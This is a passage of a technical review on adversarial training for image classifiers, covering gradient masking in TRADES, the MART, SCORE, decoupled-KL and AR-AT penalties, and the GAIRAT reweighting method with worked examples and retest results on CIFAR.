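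To find out what had happened, Li and colleagues measured how far the training attack was from convergence. They used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which uses the gradient at the attack's final point to estimate how much more the loss could rise within the budget. Suppose an attack with a budget of 8 changes two colour values by +8 and −3, and the gradients at that point are 0.2 and −0.1. The first value has reached its limit, but the second could still move by 5 in the direction that raises the loss. This would add about 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the FOSC is 0.5. A value of zero means that following the gradient can't improve the attack further.

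The unstable runs had high values. In these runs, the attack stopped at points where the loss could still rise, as happens when the gradient changes direction abruptly between nearby images. Li and colleagues identified gradient masking as the cause, based on this and other measurements of the gradients and the inner maximisation. The model had learned to obstruct the short attack used in training. PGD with a similar number of steps also failed at test time, but AutoAttack exposed the weakness because its attacks are more varied.

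Some unstable runs later returned to the regular state without intervention. This suggested that a disturbance at the right moment might push training out of the masked state, and Li and colleagues proposed adding Gaussian noise to the inputs whenever the FOSC rises above a threshold. They also recommended two simpler remedies, changing the training settings or restarting with another seed.

The study shows that unstable runs occur but gives only a rough idea of how often. Seven unstable seeds out of ten are consistent with a true rate of about 35% to 93%, and even zero out of ten would not rule out a rate of one in four. The unstable runs end in gradient masking, but it is still largely unknown why some seeds reach that state and others do not. The noise remedy requires users to choose a threshold for their own data and network.

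No other group appears to have published a replication. Experiments by Ye and colleagues provide some indirect evidence because they include several seeds at β = 3. Average robust accuracy in those runs was 50.23% under 20-step PGD and 47.51% under AutoAttack, a difference of 2.7 points, and the AutoAttack results varied little between seeds. At β = 6 the difference was 2.8 points. These runs were therefore stable, but they used CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues had found instability less likely. They do not contradict the results for CIFAR-100.

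*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the gradient of the TRADES loss as relatively stable, because the cross-entropy on clean images dominates the loss in the first epochs. Here, stability means that the training gradient changes little when the model's parameters change slightly. A run can have that property early on and still end with masked gradients, so this earlier finding does not conflict with the study.

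The instability does not affect the main TRADES result, because the published CIFAR-10 model used β = 6 and years of strong attacks have lowered its measured robust accuracy by less than four points. It does cast doubt on CIFAR-100 results that come from a single run with a low β and were tested only with PGD.

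## MART, SCORE and decoupled KL: later changes to the penalty

TRADES applies its penalty with the same strength, β, to every image and measures the change in the prediction with the KL divergence. Among later methods, MART strengthens the penalty for images that the model misclassifies, SCORE replaces the KL divergence with a squared distance, and decoupled KL changes how the penalty's gradients reach the clean and perturbed predictions. Other methods compare values inside the network instead of the final probabilities.

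### MART: a stronger penalty for misclassified images

An image that the model misclassifies without any attack has no correct prediction to protect, yet PGD-AT and TRADES treat it like any other. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested whether such images affect robustness differently. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, then selected the 13% of clean training images that it misclassified and an equally large sample of those that it classified correctly. They retrained the network several times, each time treating one of these subsets differently from the rest of the data, and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD.

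| Change in training | Effect when applied to misclassified images | Effect when applied to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Robust accuracy fell sharply | Robust accuracy fell slightly |
| One attack step instead of ten | Almost no effect | Robust accuracy tended to fall |
| KL penalty added to the loss | Robust accuracy rose clearly | Robust accuracy rose less |

A weak attack was enough for the misclassified images, but the choice of loss for them made a large difference. However, the experiment doesn't separate misclassification from difficulty. A sample of correctly classified images includes many easy ones, and images that the model only just gets right might have behaved much like the misclassified ones.

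Wang and colleagues built these findings into a new error count. An image adds one error if the model misclassifies its perturbed version. It adds another if the model misclassifies the clean image and the perturbation also changes the predicted class. Correctly classified images don't need the second count, because for them a changed prediction and a misclassification under attack are the same event. Replacing the counts with smooth functions gives the loss of misclassification-aware adversarial training, or MART:

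$$\mathcal L_{\text{MART}}=-\ln p_y(\tilde x)-\ln\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\tilde x)\Big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

The first two terms form the boosted cross-entropy, which is the PGD-AT loss plus a term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. The last factor is an instance weight on the penalty, equal to 1 minus the model's probability for the true class on the clean image. It is close to 1 for badly misclassified images and close to 0 for images classified correctly with confidence.

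In the running example, with clean probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and perturbed ones of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the boosted cross-entropy is −ln 0.4 − ln 0.5 = 1.609. With λ = 5, the penalty is 5 × 0.2085 × 0.3 = 0.313, so the MART loss is 1.92. If the true class's clean probability had been 0.3, the weight would have been 0.7 instead of 0.3.

Most of that loss comes from the boosted cross-entropy, which also changes the gradient. For the perturbed logits, the ordinary cross-entropy has the gradient (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1). The additional term adds (−0.4, 0.5, −0.1), for a total of (−1, 1, 0). A training step therefore raises the true class's logit and lowers its strongest rival's by equal amounts, and leaves the third logit unchanged.

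Unlike TRADES, MART has no separate loss on the clean image. Suppose again that an update changes both predictions to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The clean probability of the true class drops, but the MART loss still falls from 1.92 to 1.20, and it would fall even with λ = 0. The TRADES loss falls only if β is above about 1.6. MART is therefore mainly a way to gain robustness, and its loss has no term that protects clean accuracy as directly as the first term of TRADES does.

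MART also uses the same attack as PGD-AT, so it avoids cases where the TRADES attack corrects a wrong prediction and the penalty then discourages the correction. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from using the KL divergence in the attack instead.

MART's loss was tested by removing or replacing its parts when training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD. Removing the instance weight, the KL term or both lowered robust accuracy markedly. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly reduced overfitting after about 80 epochs. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with the ordinary one also lowered robust accuracy throughout, and computing it on clean images led to severe overfitting.

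The main experiments also included CW, an attack that runs PGD on the logit margin. The robust accuracies below are the highest that each method reached during training with the wide network.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 84.44% | 47.55% | 45.98% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.90% | 50.25% | 48.29% |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 83.07% | 55.57% | 54.87% |
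| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-AT | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 51.98% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 54.58% |

MART had about the same clean accuracy as TRADES and clearly higher robust accuracy. When both used 500,000 extra unlabelled images, MART's robust accuracy was again higher (65.04% against 63.10%), but its clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower. Wang and colleagues also tested for gradient masking. Stronger attacks succeeded more often than weaker ones, and an attack that uses no gradients did no better than PGD.

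MART's advantage over TRADES has mostly disappeared under AutoAttack. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) trained both methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two networks for each dataset, in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. MART was less robust than TRADES in three of the four cases. With the wide network on CIFAR-10, MART had 86.10% clean and 49.11% robust accuracy, compared with 84.33% and 51.75% for TRADES. The exception was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where MART's robust accuracy was 2.4 points higher. These were newly trained models, so differences in training may explain part of the reversal. Even so, MART's lead of several points under PGD is not good evidence of a general gain.

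Papers also disagree about whether misclassified images deserve more emphasis at all. *A3T* (2022) attributes many of these errors to nearby training images of other classes, which prevent the model from fitting the misclassified image. On this view, MART fills the area around such an image with examples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one. A3T instead reduces the influence of misclassified images on the decision boundary by generating training examples with lower loss.

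### SCORE: allowing the prediction to change with the input

MART keeps the assumption that a robust model should give the same probabilities for every perturbation within the budget. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that this assumption is a cause of the trade-off. A small change to a blurred image of a cat may make the cat slightly harder to recognise, even though the correct label is still "cat", and an accurate model would then become slightly less certain.

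Let $p_d(x)$ be the true class probabilities for an image $x$ and $p_\theta(x)$ the model's. The usual robust error compares the model's prediction at the perturbed image with the truth at the clean one. Pang and colleagues compare both at the perturbed image, and call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{usual}}=\mathbb E\max_{\tilde x}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tilde x)\big),\qquad \mathcal R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb E\max_{\tilde x}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(\tilde x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tilde x)\big)$$

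For example, suppose there are only two images, equally common and within the budget of each other. Their true probabilities of "cat" and "dog" are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). One model predicts these probabilities exactly, and another predicts (0.65, 0.35) for both images.

| Model | Usual error, KL | SCORE, KL | Usual error, Euclidean distance | SCORE, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.022 | 0 | 0.141 | 0 |
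| Same prediction for both images | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

The usual error is lower for the second model, although its probabilities are wrong for both images, so minimising this error favours predictions that are too smooth. SCORE is zero for the exact model, so by this definition the most accurate model is also the most robust.

SCORE is difficult to minimise directly, because an attack on it needs to know how the true probabilities change from pixel to pixel. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this with generative methods, but the estimates were too noisy to be of much use. They avoided the problem by replacing the KL divergence with a distance $D$ that satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The KL divergence does not have this property. With such a distance,

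$$\big|\mathcal R^{D}_{\text{usual}}-C^{D}\big|\le\mathcal R^{D}_{\text{SCORE}}\le\mathcal R^{D}_{\text{usual}}+C^{D}$$

where $C^D$ is the average of the largest distance between the true probabilities at an image and at any point within its budget. It depends on the data and not on the model. The right-hand inequality justifies training on the usual error, which needs no knowledge of the truth at perturbed images. The left-hand one gives a warning. In the two-image example, $C^D$ is 0.141. Lowering the usual error from 0.141 to 0.071 forces SCORE to rise from 0 to at least 0.071, which is exactly its value for the second model.

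Pang and colleagues offer this as a tentative explanation for why robust accuracy on test images begins to fall late in adversarial training. In a one-dimensional simulation with $C^D$ of about 0.12, SCORE fell at first, then rose once the usual error dropped below that value.

Plain distances trained poorly. With PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, the Euclidean distance gave clean accuracies of 76% to 78% at three learning rates, compared with about 83% for the KL divergence. The likely reason is that a distance grows too slowly to put much emphasis on images that the model has not yet learned. The bounds extend to increasing convex functions of a distance, which include its square, and squared error gave 81% to 83%. For TRADES, the new loss is

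$$\mathcal L=\big\|p(x)-e_y\big\|_2^2+\beta\max_{\tilde x}\big\|p(x)-p(\tilde x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the running example, the first term is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 and the squared distance between the two predictions is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the loss is 0.86 with β = 4. If a stronger perturbation changed the prediction to (0.01, 0.89, 0.1), the squared distance would grow about fivefold, to 0.95, while the KL divergence would grow almost thirteenfold, to 2.68. Squared error therefore puts less emphasis on the images whose predictions change most under attack.

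Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times for each loss, without additional data, and tested it with AutoAttack:

| Method | Measure | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| PGD-AT | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |

Squared error raised clean accuracy by two points in TRADES and robust accuracy by one point in PGD-AT, while the other accuracy stayed about the same in each case. It needs no additional computation. Also clipping the loss values slightly improved both clean and robust accuracy in both methods.

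The gains looked larger with a million generated training images. A wide network trained with squared error and β = 3 had 88.61% clean and 61.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an earlier model trained with the KL divergence had 85.97% and 60.73%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 59.18% to 63.66%, again with slightly higher robust accuracy. But much of the gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from the lower β. With squared error and β = 6, clean accuracy averaged only 86.64%, and robust accuracy was 60.78%, about the same as with β = 3. The KL models weren't trained with a range of β values for this comparison, so it is unclear how much they would have gained from the same adjustment.

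These results support using squared error more than they support the theory behind it. If the true probabilities hardly change within the budget, $C^D$ is close to zero and SCORE is almost the same as the usual error. Pang and colleagues could not measure $C^D$ on real images, and they assume that the most likely class stays the same within the budget. The wide separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured also makes large changes seem unlikely for most images. Squared error may help simply because it limits the influence of extreme examples. Pang and colleagues accept that some trade-off remains in practice, which they attribute to limited training data.

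### Decoupled KL: changing how the gradients flow

Another response is to keep the KL divergence but change the gradients that it produces. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that its gradients are identical to those of a sum of two simpler losses. Write $p$ and $\tilde p$ for the clean and perturbed probabilities, and $\Delta_{jk}=z_j-z_k$ and $\tilde\Delta_{jk}$ for the differences between the logits of classes $j$ and $k$. Then

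$$\mathcal L_{\text{DKL}}=\frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{j,k}\mathrm{sg}(p_jp_k)\big(\Delta_{jk}-\mathrm{sg}(\tilde\Delta_{jk})\big)^2-\beta\sum_k\mathrm{sg}(p_k)\ln\tilde p_k$$

The stop-gradient, sg, makes the training software treat a value as a constant when it computes gradients. The first part is a weighted squared error between logit differences, and it changes only the clean prediction. The second part is a cross-entropy that uses the clean probabilities as a soft label, and it changes only the perturbed prediction. With α = β = 1, the gradients are those of the KL divergence.

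In the running example, the squared error is 0.172 and the cross-entropy is 1.010. Their sum of 1.182 differs from the KL divergence of 0.2085, but the gradients match:

| Gradient with respect to | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logits | 0.246 | −0.225 | −0.021 |
| Perturbed logits | −0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

Gradient descent on the cross-entropy part raises the score of the correct class on the perturbed image, while descent on the squared error lowers that score on the clean image. The penalty therefore closes the gap between the two predictions partly by making the clean one worse.

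Cui and colleagues made two changes. First, they removed the stop-gradient from $\tilde\Delta_{jk}$, so that the squared error also acts on the perturbed logits. In the example, the clean gradient stays the same, but the perturbed gradient becomes (−0.546, 0.525, 0.021), which almost doubles the push towards the correct class.

Second, Cui and colleagues changed the weights $p_jp_k$, which depend on the prediction for a single image and can mislead training when that prediction is wrong. Suppose the model gives an image of class 1 the clean probabilities (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The weight for classes 2 and 3 is then 0.06 and the weight for classes 1 and 3 is 0.03, so a comparison between two wrong classes counts for more than one involving the correct class. They replaced the image's own probabilities with the average prediction for all images of its true class. If that average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1),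 the two weights become 0.02 and 0.07.

They called the result the improved KL loss and tested the changes on CIFAR-100. The baseline was a strengthened version of TRADES that also perturbs the model's parameters and increases the perturbation budget during training.

| Penalty | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled form, no changes | 62.54% | 30.20% |
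| Squared error also acts on perturbed logits | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Class averages added as well | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The decoupled form performed about as well as the original, as the proof implies. The new gradient path added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. This path helps more in knowledge distillation, where a network learns to imitate a fixed teacher. The squared error in the original loss has no effect in that setting because it acts only on the teacher. Adding the new path raised accuracy on ImageNet from 71.03% to 71.80%.

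The class averages account for most of the improvement, but only if the logits are first divided by a "temperature" of 4, as Cui and colleagues did, to make the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, robust accuracy was 31.35% but clean accuracy was only 59.99%, almost three points below the baseline. The gain in clean accuracy therefore depends on how evenly the loss weights the pairs of classes.

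The size of that gain is also uncertain. In further tests, Cui and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 63.40% for a model with the same robust accuracy of 31.91%. If 63.40% is correct, clean accuracy rose by half a point instead of three.

On CIFAR-10, the new loss reached 84.80% clean accuracy and 57.09% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.36% and 56.17% for an earlier method that also perturbed the model's parameters during training. With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 67.31% to 67.75%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%. On CIFAR-100 with 50 million generated images, clean accuracy rose from 72.58% to 73.85% and robust accuracy from 38.83% to 39.18%. The two models trained on generated images had the best robust accuracies reported at the time for their architecture, WideResNet-28-10, but much of that robustness came from the generated data.

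*Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later kept the class-level information but made the weights smoother, because the original weights had slowed convergence for classes with high predicted probabilities.

### Penalties on internal representations

All of these penalties compare the model's outputs. Waseda and colleagues instead compared representations, which are the lists of intermediate values computed by a network's layers. They compared the clean and perturbed representations from late layers, which they had found more effective than comparing logits. They started with a simple loss that adds the distance between the two representations to the cross-entropy on both images. It worked badly, and they identified two reasons.

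The first is gradient conflict. For more than 40% of the network's parameters, the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss pointed in opposite directions. A symmetric penalty can reduce the distance between the two representations by moving the perturbed one towards the clean one, which repairs it, or by moving the clean one towards the perturbed one, which damages it. Moving the clean representation resembles the effect of the KL penalty on the clean logits in the running example. Waseda and colleagues confirmed that a penalty that moved only the clean representation caused strong conflict, so they blocked this movement with a stop-gradient.

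The other reason is batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread over a batch of images. Clean and perturbed images have different statistics, so statistics computed over a mixture of the two fit neither well. Waseda and colleagues therefore used separate normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images during training. The finished model uses only the layers for perturbed images, so inputs don't have to be sorted into clean and perturbed first.

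The resulting method, AR-AT, has the loss

$$\mathcal L=a\,\ell(\tilde x,y)+b\,\ell(x,y)+\gamma\,\mathrm{Dist}\big(h(\tilde v),\mathrm{sg}(v)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $v$ and $\tilde v$ are the clean and perturbed representations, and Dist is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them. The predictor $h$ is a small network that estimates the clean representation from the perturbed one and makes training more stable. The full method sets $a$ to the clean training accuracy in the previous epoch and $b$ to 1 minus that accuracy, so the emphasis shifts to perturbed images as the model improves on clean ones.

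The predictor and the separate normalisation layers mean that AR-AT changes more than the loss, although only during training. A step-by-step test with ResNet-18 shows how much these additions matter. It used fixed values of $a$ and $b$ and a penalty on one layer:

| Version | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 82.93% | 46.50% | 60.23% | 19.66% |
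| Stop-gradient only | 82.47% | 45.21% | 61.55% | 20.15% |
| Separate normalisation only | 84.35% | 47.96% | 62.41% | 22.45% |
| Both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 67.04% | 22.25% |
| Both, with predictor | 87.23% | 49.30% | 67.64% | 22.42% |

The stop-gradient removed most of the gradient conflict, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered both clean and robust accuracy when used alone, so gradient conflict cannot fully explain the trade-off. Waseda and colleagues found that the stop-gradient also weakens the penalty and lets the clean and perturbed representations move further apart, which makes shared normalisation layers more harmful. With separate normalisation layers, the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy on both datasets.

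The normalisation layers have a strong effect. When Waseda and colleagues switched a trained CIFAR-10 model to the layers meant for clean images, leaving all other parameters the same, its clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%.

With the full method, ResNet-18 reached 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was almost 13 points higher than with TRADES (67.51% against 54.74%), and robust accuracy was about the same (23.38% against 23.60%). The wide network had much higher clean accuracy than TRADES on both datasets, but its robust accuracy was lower by 1.0 and 2.7 points. Averaging its parameters over the later part of training raised its robust accuracy above that of TRADES on both datasets, but the TRADES models were not averaged.

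The simple penalty made clean and perturbed representations more similar than any other method tested, with a cosine similarity of 0.9985, where 1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction. AR-AT had a lower similarity, 0.945, but was more accurate both with and without an attack. This fits the argument of Pang and colleagues that allowing too little change can hurt accuracy, although their argument was about output probabilities.

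Waseda and colleagues reported that TRADES has the same two problems and that making its penalty one-sided improves it significantly. Cui and colleagues instead kept the gradient on the clean logits and added one on the perturbed logits.

Some methods avoid the conflict by using a second network. LBGAT trains a robust model to match the clean predictions of an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, it gave ResNet-18 85.00% clean and 48.85% robust accuracy, better than TRADES on both measures. Waseda and colleagues attribute this success to the separation of the networks, which have their own normalisation layers and do not pass gradients to each other. In their experiments, the simple representation penalty also worked better when the clean and perturbed images passed through separate networks. *D2R* (2025) likewise trains a target model with a guide model. It penalises differences with both the KL divergence,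 chosen for its sensitivity to subtle changes in probability, and squared error, which measures the overall deviation.

AR-AT uses a single network, so it needs less memory in training than methods with a separate teacher, but it depends on batch normalisation. Transformers usually use a different kind of normalisation, and Waseda and colleagues left open whether separate normalisation layers would help in transformers. They also found no general rule for choosing which layers to penalise in a new architecture, although any choice among the late layers worked reasonably well on their two networks.

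## GAIRAT: more weight on examples that are quickly attacked

MART varies the strength of its penalty from image to image, but weights every image equally in its main loss term. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced GAIRAT, which weights the adversarial loss for each image. It gives a large weight to images that PGD can push across the decision boundary in a few steps, and almost none to images that withstand most or all of the attack. GAIRAT raised accuracy under PGD by about six points, but it was less robust than PGD-AT in later tests with other attacks.

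### The capacity argument

Adversarial training has to fit a whole box of altered images around each training image. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so a box can hold up to 17 to the power of 3,072 images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argued that smoothing the model's output over these boxes uses up its capacity, even in networks with far more parameters than ordinary training needs.

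They tested this by training networks of several sizes with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. With ordinary training, a ResNet-18 can fit all the clean training images, but with PGD-AT none of the networks came close to zero error on the perturbed ones. Adding many more parameters reduced that error only by a small factor. They also varied the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 16/255 for the ResNet-18. The error on perturbed training images rose markedly with the budget, and at 16/255 the network could hardly fit even the clean images.

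"Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" argues that if a model's capacity is scarce, training should use it where it affects the decision boundary. The paper plots the logits of a robust ResNet-18 in two dimensions and colours each image by the number of PGD steps needed to flip its prediction. Images that needed fewer steps generally lay closer to the boundary between two classes. The idea resembles the support vector machine, an older classifier whose boundary depends mainly on the training points nearest to it.

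Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argued for explicit weights even though cross-entropy already gives higher losses to harder images. A model trained on the worst perturbations learns to prevent large losses, which they said makes the size of the loss a less reliable guide to which images matter. They also linked equal weights to overfitting. In PGD-AT, more and more training images withstand the attack, with a sudden jump when the learning rate first drops. On their account, these images then outweigh the few that the model still gets wrong, and robust accuracy on test images starts to fall.

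In the experiments, these networks did not fit the perturbed images within 100 epochs, which could be due to the length of training as well as the size of the network. Limited capacity also cannot explain most of the errors on new images. For example, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network fitted its perturbed training images well but generalised poorly.

### From attack steps to weights

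GAIRAT uses the attack that PGD-AT already runs to measure how close an image is to the decision boundary. A counter, κ, starts at 0 and increases by 1 before each of the $K$ attack steps if the model still classifies the current version of the image correctly. An image whose prediction flips on the third step has κ = 3, and an image that the model misclassifies without any attack has κ = 0. The attack always runs all $K$ steps, so the perturbed images are the same as in PGD-AT.

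The count then determines the weight:

$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the weight lies between 0 and 1 and falls as κ grows. The offset λ moves the point at which it falls. For κ = 3, $K$ = 10 and λ = 0, the expression in brackets is 5 × 0.4 = 2, and the weight is (1 + 0.964)/2 = 0.982. Other values show how steep the function is:

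| PGD steps needed, κ | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with λ = 0 | 0.99995 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |
| Weight with λ = −1 | 0.9997 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.000006 |

If an image has κ = 10, the attack changes the model's prediction either on the last step or not at all, and the image's weight is almost zero in both cases. A very large λ gives every image a weight of 1, which makes GAIRAT equivalent to PGD-AT.

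Finally, GAIRAT divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. Suppose a batch holds four images with κ = 3, 5, 10 and 10. With λ = 0, the first image gets 66% of the total weight and the second 34%. The other two, which withstood the attack, get about 0.003% each, so they have practically no influence on the update. PGD-AT would give each image 25%. If the first image is the running example, with a PGD-AT loss of 0.916, its weight $w_i$ in the general loss is 2.65 and its term is 2.43.

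The count means little until the model has learned a reasonable boundary, so all weights stay at 1 during a burn-in period. The burn-in lasted for the first 30 of 100 epochs in the main ResNet-18 experiments and the first 60 of 120 with a wide network. Shortening it increased robustness under PGD and slightly lowered clean accuracy. A smaller λ had a similar effect.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues chose the formula by trial and left open which weight function is best. They also tried a straight line and a gentler S-shaped curve, which give images with κ = 10 weights of 0.09 and 0.007. The tanh formula, which gives these images the least weight, had the highest accuracy, although only against 20-step PGD, the kind of attack used in training.

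The effect of the GAIRAT weight also depends on which part of the loss it multiplies. Applying it to the cross-entropy part of MART's loss raised accuracy under PGD, but using it in place of MART's own weight on the KL penalty made little difference.

### Results under PGD

The main experiments used WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, with five runs per method. They included friendly adversarial training, or FAT, which weakens the training perturbations by stopping the attack soon after the prediction flips. GAIR-FAT combines FAT with the GAIRAT weights. PGD+ is a longer attack that takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points. The table gives median accuracies across runs for the best checkpoint, which is the saved model from each run with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD.

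| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| FAT | 89.16% | 51.24% | 46.14% |
| GAIRAT | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |
| GAIR-FAT | 88.59% | 56.21% | 53.50% |

GAIRAT gained 5.9 points under 20-step PGD and lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy. GAIR-FAT beat PGD-AT by 1.7 points on clean images and 4.3 points under 20-step PGD. From this, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conjectured that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inevitable.

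Applying GAIRAT's weights to TRADES, with a wide network and β = 6, raised clean accuracy from 84.88% to 86.99% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.43% to 63.32%. Under PGD+, the gain in robust accuracy shrank from 6.9 points to 2.4, an early sign that part of it depended on the attack. GAIRAT's results stayed stable when the number of PGD steps was increased to 100, but all those attacks followed the gradient of the same cross-entropy loss.

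### Scaling the logits during the attack

Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, modified PGD only by multiplying the model's logits by a constant before computing the loss that the attack maximises. This changes only the attack's search direction, not the model's decisions.

Multiplying the logits by 10 cut GAIRAT's accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89%. The 53.76% matches the original paper's result for the last checkpoint under 20-step PGD, where PGD-AT had 46.73%. The PGD-AT and FAT models had their lowest accuracy with no scaling, so scaling helped the attacker only against GAIRAT. Hitaj and colleagues concluded that re-scaling the loss biases the model towards certain images and makes it vulnerable to attacks that scale the logits.

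A small calculation shows how scaling can help. Suppose that, partway through an attack, a three-class model gives an image of class 1 the probabilities (0.4, 0.35, 0.25). The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is (−0.6, 0.35, 0.25). The attack therefore pushes the logit of class 1 down and the other two up, with 58% of the upward push going to class 2 and 42% to class 3. But the attacker needs only one class to overtake class 1, and class 2 is closest.

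Multiplying the logits by 10 changes the probabilities to (0.786, 0.207, 0.007), and 97% of the upward push then goes to class 2. PGD uses only the signs of the input gradient, so the gradient's direction matters here but its overall size doesn't. In a ten-class problem, the unscaled attack may split this push among nine wrong classes.

Scaling up the logits hid the gradient in the earlier example of gradient masking. Here, it corrects the gradient's direction, which is otherwise poor for the attack because the probabilities are so even.

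The GAIRAT weights could plausibly produce such even probabilities. Cross-entropy normally keeps raising the true class's score on images that the model already classifies correctly, which widens the gaps between the logits. GAIRAT almost removes this effect for images that withstand the attack. The weights can then reinforce the problem, because κ comes from the same cross-entropy attack. If PGD's steps are ineffective on an image, that image gets a high κ and almost no weight, as a robust image would. Small logit margins are also central to the later work on MAIL and SOVR.

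### Retests with AutoAttack

Three later papers include their own training runs of GAIRAT and PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, with both methods tested using AutoAttack: *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022).

| Retest | Network | PGD-AT, 20-step PGD | PGD-AT, AutoAttack | GAIRAT, 20-step PGD | GAIRAT, AutoAttack |
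|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10 | 53.66% | 50.96% | 56.69% | 42.26% |
| *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* | ResNet-18 | 51.16% | 48.57% | 56.29% | 32.57% |
| *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* | WideResNet-34-10 | 57.50% | 53.98% | 67.27% | 46.41% |

GAIRAT was more robust than PGD-AT under PGD in all three, but 8 to 16 points less robust under AutoAttack. PGD-AT's accuracy was only about three points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. GAIRAT's deficit depends on the training setup, since the third paper also trained a ResNet-18 and found 41.35% under AutoAttack. When the second paper applied the weights to TRADES with a ResNet-18, accuracy at epoch 60 also rose under PGD, from 53.26% to 60.90%, but fell under AutoAttack, from 48.15% to 35.29%.

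The individual attacks in AutoAttack show where the robustness disappears. The third paper compared GAIRAT with its own method, ARoW, on the wide network:

| Attack | GAIRAT | ARoW |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD, cross-entropy | 67.27% | 58.38% |
| Adaptive PGD, cross-entropy | 63.14% | 56.07% |
| Adaptive PGD, DLR loss | 46.48% | 55.17% |
| FAB | 49.35% | 56.69% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 55.19% | 63.50% |

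GAIRAT does well only against the two attacks based on the cross-entropy loss. Square Attack doesn't use the model's gradients, so it should be weaker than PGD, as it is against ARoW, but GAIRAT's accuracy is 12 points lower under Square Attack than under PGD. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) also reports that GAIRAT is less accurate under black-box attacks, which have no access to the model's gradients, than under 100-step PGD. Together with the effect of logit scaling, these results are strong evidence of gradient masking.

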